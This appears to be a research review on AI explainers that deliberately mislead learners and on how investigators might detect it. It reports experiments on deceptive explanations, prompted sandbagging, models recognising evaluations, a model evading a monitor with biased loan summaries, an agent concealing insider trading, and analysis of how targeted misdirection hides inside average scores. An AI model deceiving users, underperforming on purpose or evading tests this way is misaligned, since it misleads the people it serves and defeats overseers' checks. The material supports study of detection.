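In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the explanations themselves false. They edited correct explanations written by people to support the wrong answer. One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. In the correct explanation, strawberries grow very close to the ground, which the researchers changed to high up on a tree. They then gave the teacher examples like this, with wrong answers, and it wrote its own explanations on the same pattern.

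The student still scored higher than it did alone, reaching between 62.7 and 69.9 per cent depending on how many questions the teacher explained. With ordinary explanations it scored between 63.0 and 71.3 per cent. The false examples reduced the benefit of the teaching by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

One likely reason is that the teacher, like the ordinary teacher, apparently explained the questions where it expected help to be most useful. Another is that the deception often failed. Saha and colleagues say that many of the explanations were still helpful, perhaps because a small model that has seen a few false explanations keeps producing true facts. They also say that more than half of the deceptive explanations made the student's answer wrong, which can't be literally correct. A student that started at 58.5 per cent and lost more than 50 points could not have finished above 50, even if the teacher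 had corrected all its original mistakes.

In the same study, explanations that were not meant to mislead also lowered students' scores. When Flan-T5-Large taught the stronger Flan-T5-XL, the student's score fell from 68.1 to 61.9 per cent. When LLaMA-7B taught the much larger LLaMA-65B, the score fell from 77.6 to 69.1 per cent. This loss of 8.4 points was slightly larger than the one caused by the deliberately misleading teacher.

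| What the teacher did | Meant to mislead? | Student alone | Student with explanations | Explanatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave ordinary explanations on the 60% of questions where it expected them to hurt most | Yes | 58.5% | 50.8% | −7.7 |
| Gave explanations modelled on false ones on 60% of questions | Yes | 58.5% | 68.7% | +10.2 |
| Gave ordinary explanations on the 60% of questions where it expected them to help most | No | 58.5% | 71.2% | +12.7 |
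| Explained every question to a stronger student | No | 68.1% | 61.9% | −6.3 |

A student can therefore end up better off with a deliberately deceptive teacher, or worse off with an honest one. The sizes of these effects are probably a poor guide to current models, and the researchers did not report a teacher that combined false explanations with a harmful choice of questions. Still, both effects appeared in a single study with one type of test.

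### False explanations of news headlines

People were much easier to mislead than Flan-T5-Large. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) asked 128 people to rate 14 news headlines, some true and some false, on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Participants rated each headline before and after reading an explanation written by the language model GPT-3, so each of the 1,792 judgements can be compared with the same person's unassisted rating of the same headline.

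The researchers had GPT-3 explain why each headline was true and why it was false. They ranked the explanations by similarity to the headline and lack of repetition, then checked the top-ranked ones for truth and logic. Participants did not know that some explanations were deceptive.

| | Accuracy before any explanation | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
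| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

Deceptive explanations lowered accuracy by 37 points on false headlines and 11 on true ones. If both kinds of headline count equally, the average loss is about 24 points, which is also the average gain from honest explanations. Attributing the explanation to a human fact-checker rather than an AI system made no significant difference.

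The accuracy score gives partial credit depending on where a rating falls on the scale, so these figures are not percentages of right answers. Someone who always chose the middle would presumably score 50. A score of 25.8 means people ended up well on the wrong side of the middle, but the binomial calculation for forced-choice tests does not apply to it.

Whether an explanation supported or disputed a headline seems to have mattered more than whether the explanation was honest. Explanations that a headline was true changed accuracy by 37 points when they were deceptive and 31 when they were honest. Explanations that a headline was false changed it by 11 and 17 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations would therefore have done more damage by making people believe false news than by making them doubt true news.

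### Wrong labels with and without reasons

A wrong explanation also tells people which answer to give, and that alone might mislead them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the reasons in a larger experiment, reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Each of 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After their first rating of each headline, some participants saw only a label saying it was true or false, while others also saw GPT-3's reasons for the label. The labels were sometimes wrong, and participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive.

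Deceptive explanations lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, the same as in the 2024 version of this work. The next table shows the average final ratings calculated from the researchers' regression.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label only | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Right label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong label only | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
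| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Wrong labels alone left people almost unable to tell true headlines from false ones. Adding reasons to the labels raised ratings of false headlines by another quarter of a point and lowered ratings of true ones by the same amount, so people found false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. Still, the labels alone account for about 70 per cent of the difference in effect between deceptive and honest explanations.

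Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. A wrong label alone was enough to reverse the order, with false statements averaging 3.48 and true ones 2.43. Adding reasons had no statistically significant effect beyond that of the label. People may have known too little about the trivia to question a label, whereas they had some idea of which headlines were plausible.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of headlines by 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. They suggest that false claims may be more surprising or emotional. A simpler reason is that ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who correctly gives a true headline a 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The larger change therefore doesn't show that the deceptive text was more persuasive.

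The logical validity of the explanations had a smaller effect. Suppose a false headline claims that a city has banned bicycles. "The mayor signed a ban on all bicycles last week" is a logically valid reason because it would prove the headline if it were true. "Many residents complain about cyclists" is logically invalid because it could be true without any ban. Invalid reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones did (p = 0.02), but the difference was not significant for true headlines.

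This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers conclude that invalid explanations had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines, but their regression gives an increase of 0.57 points over honest feedback. According to the article, the analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but its table counts all 11,780 observations, including those from people who saw only labels. If the table is right, part of the apparent effect of logic may come from differences between the headlines.

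People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected by the deceptive explanations than others were. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

### Misleading people with true statements

An explainer can lead people to a worse choice without making anything up. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, showed 50 people maps with several routes between two points, each marked with its travel time. People first chose a route alone, as a baseline, then chose again after seeing an AI system's recommendation. The researchers had designed the systems to promote a route for reasons other than the driver's benefit, such as a shop owner paying to have more drivers pass the shop. The recommended route was typically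 longer.

Four systems gave different kinds of explanation:

- One wrote at length about road layout, topography and traffic signals. Everything it wrote was true, but none of it helped with the choice.
- Another compared its preferred route only with slower ones and left out the better alternatives.
- A third gave general formulas relating time, distance and speed.
- The last flattered people for their good taste in routes.

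The first two got people to change their choice more than 43 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the formulas and 18 per cent for the flattery. Forty-four of the 50 participants changed their minds at least once. At the end, 40 per cent wanted the long-winded system in their own car and 38 per cent wanted the one that made selective comparisons.

A fifth system recommended a bad route without an explicit explanation and changed people's choices only 10.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that much of the other systems' influence came from their explanations. But the fifth system also displayed a table that ranked the routes by speed, so people could easily see that its recommendation was slow. Masters and colleagues counted changed choices and did not report how much travel time people lost. Their results therefore show that true but irrelevant or selective explanations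 can change decisions, but not how large the explanations' effect was.

### Advisers assigned to the wrong answer

The people in these experiments had little chance to question what they read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested dishonest advisers on people who could question them. The researchers trained human judges, kept the 21 best, and gave them two-option questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. An AI adviser with access to the story argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. That answer was right in half of the cases, and the judge did not know which ones.

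GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each of the adviser's arguments, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The adviser could quote the story, but software marked which quotations appeared in the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. In one version of the experiment the human judge questioned the adviser directly, and in the other the judge read an exchange between the adviser and another AI model.

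Human judges got 60 per cent right without an adviser and an average of 78 per cent right with one, even though half of the advisers were trying to mislead them.

Khan and colleagues say that the dishonest advisers caused low accuracy, but the average limits how low it can have been. Since the two kinds of adviser count equally,

accuracy with dishonest adviser = 2 × 78 − accuracy with honest adviser

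If the judges had scored 100 per cent with honest advisers, they would have scored 56 with dishonest ones, only 4 points below the baseline of 60. If they had scored 90 with honest advisers, they would have scored 66 with dishonest ones, above the baseline. The baseline is also uncertain by at least a few points, because it comes from a different set of 24 questions. Dishonest advisers may therefore have left these judges no worse off than having no adviser.

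This is possible because even a dishonest adviser had to give the judges some information about the story. The judges could ask questions, check which quotations were real and notice when an answer didn't fit. They presumably also had more reason to be suspicious than someone reading what looks like a fact-check of a headline.

Of the mistakes judges made with an adviser, 74 per cent came from failing to get the adviser to reveal a key passage. The adviser had quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Only 14 per cent of the mistakes involved a judge who agreed with an adviser that had offered no plausible evidence.

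AI judges were probably much more vulnerable. They scored 48 per cent without an adviser and 54 per cent with one. By the same arithmetic, if honest advisers had raised their score to 90 per cent, dishonest ones would have lowered it to 18. Their score with dishonest advisers could have stayed at 48 or above only if their score with honest ones was 60 or lower. A judge that believed every adviser would score 100 per cent with honest ones and 0 with dishonest ones, for an average of 50.

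When the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, AI judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate overall. The judges therefore seem more likely to have trusted the advisers too much than to have ignored them and guessed, which could also have produced an average near 50. Selecting the most persuasive arguments also helped dishonest advisers more than honest ones. The researchers suggest that the models' training had already made them good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

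Khan and colleagues also found that the models of that time often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. To reduce this, the researchers revised the instructions and used the most plausible wrong answer to each question. The experiments ended in January 2024, so the small loss among human judges may not hold for newer models that argue for wrong answers more skilfully.

Both human and AI judges did better when a second adviser argued for the other answer. Humans then got 88 per cent right and AI judges 76 per cent, even though one of the two advisers was always defending a wrong answer. A misleading argument does less harm when the learner also hears from someone with a reason to point out what it leaves out.

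### False worked examples

In all these experiments, the explanation was about the question the learner had to answer. False explanations of other questions can have almost no effect, as *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* found with GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the model questions with randomly chosen wrong answers and asked it to explain why those answers were correct. They then put five of these questions, with their wrong answers and false explanations, in the prompt and tested the model on new questions.

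| Examples in the prompt | MedMCQA (medical exams) | MedQA (medical exams) | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without explanations | 51.7% | 52.1% | 46.8% |
| Right answers with explanations | 56.6% | 59.6% | 59.7% |
| Wrong answers with explanations | 56.0% | 59.4% | 59.1% |

The false explanations lowered scores by less than one point compared with explanations of right answers, and raised them by 4 to 12 points compared with examples that had no explanations. The researchers think the way an explanation is phrased affects the model more than whether it is correct. Even a false explanation shows the model how to reason through a question before it answers.

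This seems to conflict with the experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which examples with flipped labels sharply lowered a model's accuracy. But those examples all followed the same wrong rule, which the model could apply to every new text. Five unrelated mistakes about medicine share no rule, so GPT-3.5 may have had nothing to learn from them except how to set out an answer.

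## Why deliberate misdirection may leave no such trace

An explainer can deliberately mislead a learner without producing a low score. In one case, a student model given deceptive explanations still scored above its unassisted baseline. Clinicians have the same trouble detecting fakers who mix right answers with wrong ones. The conclusions an investigator can draw from a normal score therefore depend on how often misdirection produces an abnormal one.

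Suppose learners scored below chance in 20 per cent of cases where the explainer meant to mislead, and in 1 per cent of cases where it meant well. An investigator who started with even odds and then saw a below-chance score would put the probability of misdirection at about 95 per cent. Any other score would lower the probability only from 50 to about 45 per cent. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI explainers. The nearest evidence comes from models that answered test questions themselves.

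### Models told to do badly

In April 2026 Cacioli tried the clinical test on three small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers. Each question had ten options, so random guessing would get 10 per cent right. In one of the four conditions, Cacioli told the models that this was an evaluation and that they should deliberately underperform.

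Cacioli registered the analysis plan before collecting the data. Three models and four subjects gave 12 combinations, or cells, and the plan required at least three of them to fall significantly below chance. Cacioli divided the significance level of .01 by 12 to allow for the 12 tests, so a cell had to score about 6 per cent or lower to count as significantly below chance.

None of them did. The lowest score was Llama's 15.6 per cent in law. The table gives the range of scores across the four subjects and includes results for another instruction, which was to pick the option least likely to be correct.

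| Model | Honest answers | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0–63.2% | 26.8–61.6% | 2.4–12.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4–57.6% | 15.6–41.8% | 10.8–34.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7–62.6% | 22.4–60.4% | 3.0–8.4% |

Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to underperform. They repeated their earlier answers on 61 to 89 per cent of the questions, depending on the subject, so their scores provide little evidence of whether the clinical test works. Llama did respond to the instruction, giving wrong answers to 35 to 70 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but its scores fell only towards chance.

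The limit of 6 per cent was also demanding for models that knew so little. If a model gets a share a of the questions right, and then avoids its best answer every time and picks evenly among the others, it will score

(1 − a) / (k − 1)

on items with k options. In physics and law the three models got between 26 and 34 per cent right when they answered honestly. Avoiding their best answer in this way would have given them 7 or 8 per cent, which is below chance but not low enough to count. In psychology and economics they knew more, and the same strategy would have taken them to between 4 and 6 per cent. The study could therefore have detected this kind of avoidance in about half of its cells, which would have been enough to pass.

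When told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen scored as low as 2.4 per cent and Phi as low as 3.0. Cacioli says these results would remain significant under the same strict correction. With about 167 questions per cell, that is true only of the four scores of 3 per cent or lower. The next-lowest score, 5.4 per cent, is 9 right answers, and a guesser would do that badly about once in 40 attempts.

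### A favourite position

When prompted to underperform, Llama had mostly shifted its answers to options E and F. But the questions always listed their options in the same order, so the content of those answers, rather than their position, might have caused the shift. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by giving the models 2,000 questions with the options in their original order, and again with the options rotated by one to nine places.

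Rotating the options changed the text at every position, but Llama still chose E about half the time (51.2 per cent before and 49.9 per cent after). With the rotated options, it got 72.1 per cent right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. It averaged 38.0 per cent when answering honestly, so the instruction to do badly made it do much better on questions whose answer was at E.

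The registered test of individual questions gave a less clear result. Cacioli had expected a model with a simple position habit to keep the same letter after rotation more than half the time, but Llama did so on only 37.3 per cent of questions. On 19.7 per cent it chose its earlier answer again in the new position, and on the remaining 43.0 per cent it did neither. The wording of the options apparently still affected particular answers, although the overall preference for the middle letters hardly changed.

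The score at A was less than half the chance rate, even though Llama was mostly avoiding the letter and not the right answers.

Cacioli suggests treating such shifts in position as a sign of underperformance by themselves. The rate of false alarms is unknown, and a more capable model might not produce these shifts. The method is also of little use against an explainer, because the learner picks the option.

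### Ability and inclination

Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when an instruction spelled out how to choose, but they didn't when it only asked them to perform badly. In Cacioli's interpretation, a model takes "deliberately underperform" to mean something like producing worse output. It could do that by answering at random or by favouring E. Llama, by contrast, changed its answers in response to the general instruction, but its score stayed above 10 per cent in every subject even when it was told to pick the least likely option.

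More precise instructions do not always help models answer wrongly on purpose. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, told Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. A model that did this and chose evenly among the other nine options would have scored about 7 per cent. Instead, Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9 per cent of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 87.4 per cent, and both scored near chance. They also chose I when they saw no question.

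In the same study, a vague instruction to do badly lowered the two models' scores only from 38.4 to 29.9 per cent and from 40.8 to 32.6 per cent. Both models still tended to get the easier questions right. Someone who saw only the lower scores would probably think the models were slightly weaker than they are.

Even recent models can have difficulty ruling out an answer when the task is to answer correctly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions with and without a "not". In 37 to 71 per cent of cases, the models repeated the answer they should have ruled out, such as "Madrid" for a city that is not the capital of Spain. The researchers traced this to a process that suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, such as Paris. If the suppression is too weak, the model still gives the original answer.

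Larger models can produce the clinical sign, scoring below chance, in some conditions. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) found that two models with a reason to fail scored 4.0 and 8.3 per cent on easy four-option arithmetic but stayed above chance on a harder test of academic knowledge. This contrast fits the formula above, since a model can reliably avoid right answers only where it knows them.

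Cacioli's results are a weak guide to current systems. The models had at most about eight billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first. They were also following an explicit instruction, whereas a model with its own reason to underperform might plan more carefully. No learner took part, so the results apply to explainers only by analogy.

### Explanations that are merely bad

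By analogy, an explainer with a reason to teach badly has easier options than leading learners to wrong answers. It can be brief, vague or disorganised. Learners then stay near their unassisted baseline or move towards chance, but they don't move systematically towards the wrong option.

Words with no useful content can do little damage to a model. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compared models fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) to score conversations with and without explanations. When random words replaced the explanations, the models did about as well as those trained without any, or slightly worse. Shuffling the words of real explanations gave better results than no explanation, though not as good as the originals.

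An investigator also can't treat an explanation's lack of effect as a sign that the explainer held back on purpose, because honest explanations often have no measurable effect either. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people did a task alone, then with help from an AI system, and then alone again. They scored higher with the help, but afterwards did no better than at the start, whether or not the system had explained its predictions. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a language model explained students' own errors to them. Neither these explanations nor generic ones reliably taught students more than just showing them the correct answer. A tutor that guided students back to the answer after each error did improve learning, so the material could be taught.

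Even an explainer that does argue for wrong answers needs learners to follow it often. Suppose learners would get a share a of the items right alone. The explainer gets them to choose a wrong answer on a share w of the items, regardless of what they know, and they answer the rest as before. Their accuracy is a(1 − w), which falls to the chance rate when

w = 1 − 1/(ka)

On two-option items, learners who would have scored 60 per cent fall to chance if the explainer misleads them on 17 per cent of the items. Learners who would have scored 90 per cent fall to chance if they are misled on 44 per cent. With four options, these thresholds rise to 58 and 72 per cent. To push scores significantly below chance, the explainer would have to mislead learners on even more items. An explainer could therefore mislead capable learners on a third of the questions and they would still score well above chance.

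### Losses hidden by the average

Those learners would at least fall below their own baseline, but only because the explainer gave them no help on the other questions. Imagine a test of 100 two-option items on which learners would get 60 right alone. An explainer teaches 90 of the items well and raises accuracy on them from 60 to 80 per cent. On the other 10 it argues for the wrong answer, and accuracy drops from 60 to 10 per cent. The explanatory effect over the whole test is

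0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 18 − 5 = +13 points

The learners finish with 73 right answers instead of 60, so by the usual measure the explainer helped them, although it deliberately misled them on every item in one group. With gains and losses of this size, it could mislead them on up to 28 per cent of the items before the average fell below the baseline.

An explainer might have good reason to mislead only on certain questions. A shop's chatbot could describe washing machines accurately and mislead customers only when they compare the shop's own brand with a rival. The accurate answers also help the shop, because they give customers grounds to trust the misleading ones.

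The affected share can also be far smaller than 10 per cent. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a long document on the model's safety. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the company apologised after researchers and developers objected, and said it would make the safeguard visible.

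*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a system card estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. At that rate, about three in four random samples of 1,000 requests would contain no affected ones. Even if the safeguard had made every affected answer wrong, overall accuracy would have dropped by at most about 0.03 percentage points.

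This was withholding rather than misdirection, and the company made the decision, not the model. But misdirection on the same scale would be just as hard to see in an average. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could target hidden changes at a particular political party or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

### Searching the subsets

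An investigator who suspects misdirection on a particular topic can score that topic separately. In the example with 100 items, learners had a 10 per cent chance of being right on each of the 10 misdirected items, so a typical learner would get 1 right. Someone guessing on 10 two-option items would score 1 or lower about once in 100 attempts.

Misdirection is harder to detect when she doesn't know which topic it affected. Suppose she divides the 100 items into 10 topics and tests each one. A learner who guessed throughout would score 1 or lower on at least one topic about 10 per cent of the time. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below .05, she can divide that limit by 10 for each topic, much as Cacioli did with 12 cells. But then a score of 1 out of 10 no longer counts, only 0. The misled learner scores 1 or lower 74 per cent of the time but 0 only 35 per cent of the time, so the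 correction halves her chance of detecting the misdirection.

Putting more items in each topic solves much of this problem. With 30 items in each of the 10 topics, a score of 7 or lower meets the stricter limit, and the misled learner would almost certainly score that low. But the test would then have 300 items, and the investigator would still have to divide them so that the misdirected items fell into the same topic. If the misdirected items were spread evenly over all 10 topics, the gain in each topic would be roughly the same as the gain on the whole test.

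Looking for losses against the baseline instead of chance would catch milder harm, but it needs the same correction. Choosing the subset after seeing the results is worse. Learners will do badly on some items by luck, and anyone who groups those items will find a large loss. The investigator can guard against this by using half the learners to find a suspicious topic and the other half to test it. If the loss appears again, it is probably real, but she still won't know whether the explainer misled the learners on purpose or misunderstood the topic.

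### Explainers that recognise a test

All of this assumes that an explainer behaves the same way during a test as at other times. *Playing Dumb*, an informal project on sandbagging, gives some reason to doubt this. In early trials, adding a list of possible answers made frontier models treat even a casually worded question as part of an evaluation. This is weak evidence because the project gives no figures for it. But below-chance scores require forced-choice items, and a model that recognised the format could give honest help until the test was over.

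Unlike a model answering multiple-choice questions itself, a model explaining a topic to a learner doesn't need to see the options. The investigator can ask for the explanation in an ordinary request and give the learner the questions afterwards. That would remove one clue that the model is being tested, but it would not make scores a reliable check. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that score-based checks missed models trained to imitate weaker ones.

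## Evidence that would separate misdirection from honest failure

To show that an AI system misled learners on purpose, an investigator first has to say what "on purpose" means for something that may not have a mind. Three conditions that she can test cover most of what matters:

1. The explainer had the right answer available.
2. It gave a particular explanation because that explanation would lower the learner's score.
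3. It would have explained differently if a lower score had no longer served a goal.

The washing-machine chatbot that favours the shop's own brand has the right answer available if it can pick out the better machine itself. It misleads deliberately if it argues for the worse machine because wrong choices earn the shop more money, and would stop doing so if the shop earned the same on every machine.

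In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention similarly. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action when another action is guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

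The same test separates misdirection from harmful side effects. A tutor might keep its explanations very short to save computing costs, even though this lowers scores. The low scores are a side effect, because the tutor would keep its explanations short even if its learners were certain to fail anyway. But the chatbot would have no reason to argue for the worse machine if customers were certain to choose it anyway, so it intends their wrong choices, though only as a means to a sale.

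*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes this "tactical" deception from deception by habit. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably not trying to change what the owner believes.

Habits and tactics are hard to tell apart in AI systems too. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. This may have been a tactic for influencing the reader without alerting the monitor, or just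 a habit of describing some nationalities harshly.

### The model's aim and the operator's instruction

An explainer can meet all three conditions while serving somebody else's goal. For example, the shop's owner may have told the chatbot to promote the house brand. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares a model in this position to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script.

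Shkolnikov tested how much of a concealment strategy a prompt has to supply. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading agent that had to report a trade made on inside information. One prompt gave the agent a motive to hide the source, since it would lose its gains if it reported truthfully. Another also supplied a tactic, presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

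An investigator could test a suspect explainer with three similar prompts: one that gives only its role, one that adds a goal, and one that also adds a misleading tactic. If learners end up worse off only when the prompt contains the tactic, whoever wrote the prompt is mainly responsible. If they also end up worse off when the prompt gives just the role and goal, the model supplied the tactic itself, perhaps by copying something from its training. If the role alone is enough to produce the harm, the cause is probably in the training, and the developer may have put it there deliberately.

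Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself, because the prompt or the training could always have supplied it. This standard may be too strict, because a person's ambitions also come from her upbringing and circumstances, and we still call them hers. For learners deciding whether to trust an explainer, it matters more whether the aim persists when the prompt changes.

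### Objections to talking about intent

Some researchers reject this kind of language altogether. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) says language models have "no mental states but only parameter values" and warns against attributing goals to them. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces such warnings to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1985.

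*Lessons from a Chimp* objects more specifically that language models can play many roles, much as an actor can play a gangster. A convincing performance is little evidence of what the actor wants or how he behaves off stage. It also asks researchers to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as an honest mistake or a model following its instructions.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the models meet key conditions for internal representation under several philosophical theories. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires.

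*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says researchers can avoid the dispute by weakening the definition of deception or by looking for states inside a model that work like beliefs and intentions. *AI Deception* (2023) weakens the definition by calling a system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, even if the system has no goal of causing those beliefs. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets aside the question of whether intentions exist.

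These definitions are useful for listing risks but too broad for an investigator, because they could cover both the shop's chatbot and the models that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval. The three conditions are narrower, and experiments can test them without settling whether the explainer has a mind. They don't fully resolve the point about actors, since an explainer that misleads people in an invented scenario may not do so in real use, so the investigator should use the prompt and setting that real learners encounter wherever she can.

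### Ruling out innocent causes

Suppose people answer four-option questions about which washing machine suits a particular household. They get 60 per cent right on their own and 50 per cent right after reading a chatbot's explanations. An investigator can remove the innocent causes of this loss one at a time.

To check for ignorance, she gives the chatbot the same questions and counts only the losses on those it answers correctly. She should do this with the shop's prompt in place, because a prompt can change a model's answers. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

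If the chatbot answers correctly both with the shop's prompt and without it, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason for its bad explanation. If it answers correctly only without the prompt, the prompt may have changed its belief, or the chatbot may be keeping up a lie. Further questions may not settle which, because a lying chatbot could also lie in its answers to them.

To find out what a model knew, an investigator should question fresh copies of it instead of asking it afterwards. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options, even though every run had been identical up to that point, so there had been no particular choice to report. A model's later account of why it gave an explanation may be just as unreliable.

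A single wrong explanation could also be an accident. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can give an answer they rate as less likely. Shkolnikov gave models a factual record and asked questions about it. When the settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, even though the models could rate the true one as more likely. The investigator should therefore collect several answers and explanations for each item.

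The learners may also have lost points because reading a long text tired or distracted them. To test this, another group can read a filler passage of the same length and reading difficulty, such as a history of laundry. If this group's scores also fall to 50 per cent, the content of the explanations probably did not cause the drop.

If the material is simply hard to explain, an honest explainer of equal ability should set learners back about as much. The investigator should compare how well the two explainers teach a subject where neither has a reason to mislead, as well as matching their own scores, because Sucholutsky and colleagues found that equally accurate teachers can differ in how well they teach. Using the same model with a neutral prompt gives a close match, but any bias from its training would affect both versions, so detecting that bias requires a different model.

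A mismatch between explainer and learner should hurt some learners more than others, so the study needs several kinds of learner, such as beginners, experts and different AI models. In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, a teacher that adapted its examples to its students did well with one student, but average accuracy dropped quickly as the class grew and became more varied. If every kind of learner ends up worse off, and they all move towards the same wrong answers, a mismatch is unlikely to be the cause. But harm to only one group does not rule out misdirection, because a misleading explainer can be tailored to one learner. The misleading teacher built by Saha and colleagues chose its questions by predicting one student's answers.

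To check for confusion, the investigator looks at which wrong options the learners chose. First, people who don't know the right answers read each explanation and say which option it supports. If confused learners guess evenly among three wrong options, about 33 of every 100 errors will fall on each. If 60 fall on the option the explanation supports, the learners were probably following the explanation.

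However, some wrong options are tempting anyway. If 55 of every 100 errors already fell on the same options without an explanation, 60 with one would mean little. The check is also useless on two-option items, which have only one wrong answer. And a sincerely mistaken explainer produces the same pattern, so the pattern suggests misdirection only on items that the chatbot answers correctly.

### Changing the incentive

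The remaining innocent possibility is that the explanations mislead people without serving a purpose. To test this, the investigator asks the same questions but changes the chatbot's incentive. The investigator might tell it in one prompt that the shop earns the same on every machine, and in another that the shop earns more on the rival's. If the chatbot becomes accurate in the first case and favours the rival in the second, a habit of praising one brand can't explain its behaviour.

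*Lessons from a Chimp* describes a study of this kind in which a model answered mathematics questions itself. When the researchers warned it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half right, it scored lower than it did without the warning.

The investigator can also change what the chatbot is told about its readers, for instance that they have already seen the right answers. Shkolnikov varied whether the trading agent's manager already knew about the inside information. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know. Whether the answer could mislead somebody therefore affected the models' choice. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. With positive wording it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negative wording it was only 8 and 1, so an investigator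 should try several wordings.

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model was pursuing the goal in its prompt. In another experiment, Shkolnikov told the agent to maximise returns. With positive wording, this instruction raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have made them more truthful when concealment forfeited the gains. The comparison was exploratory, and checks suggested that the models had not represented the payoffs reliably, but it still shows why the investigator should reverse the incentive as well as remove it.

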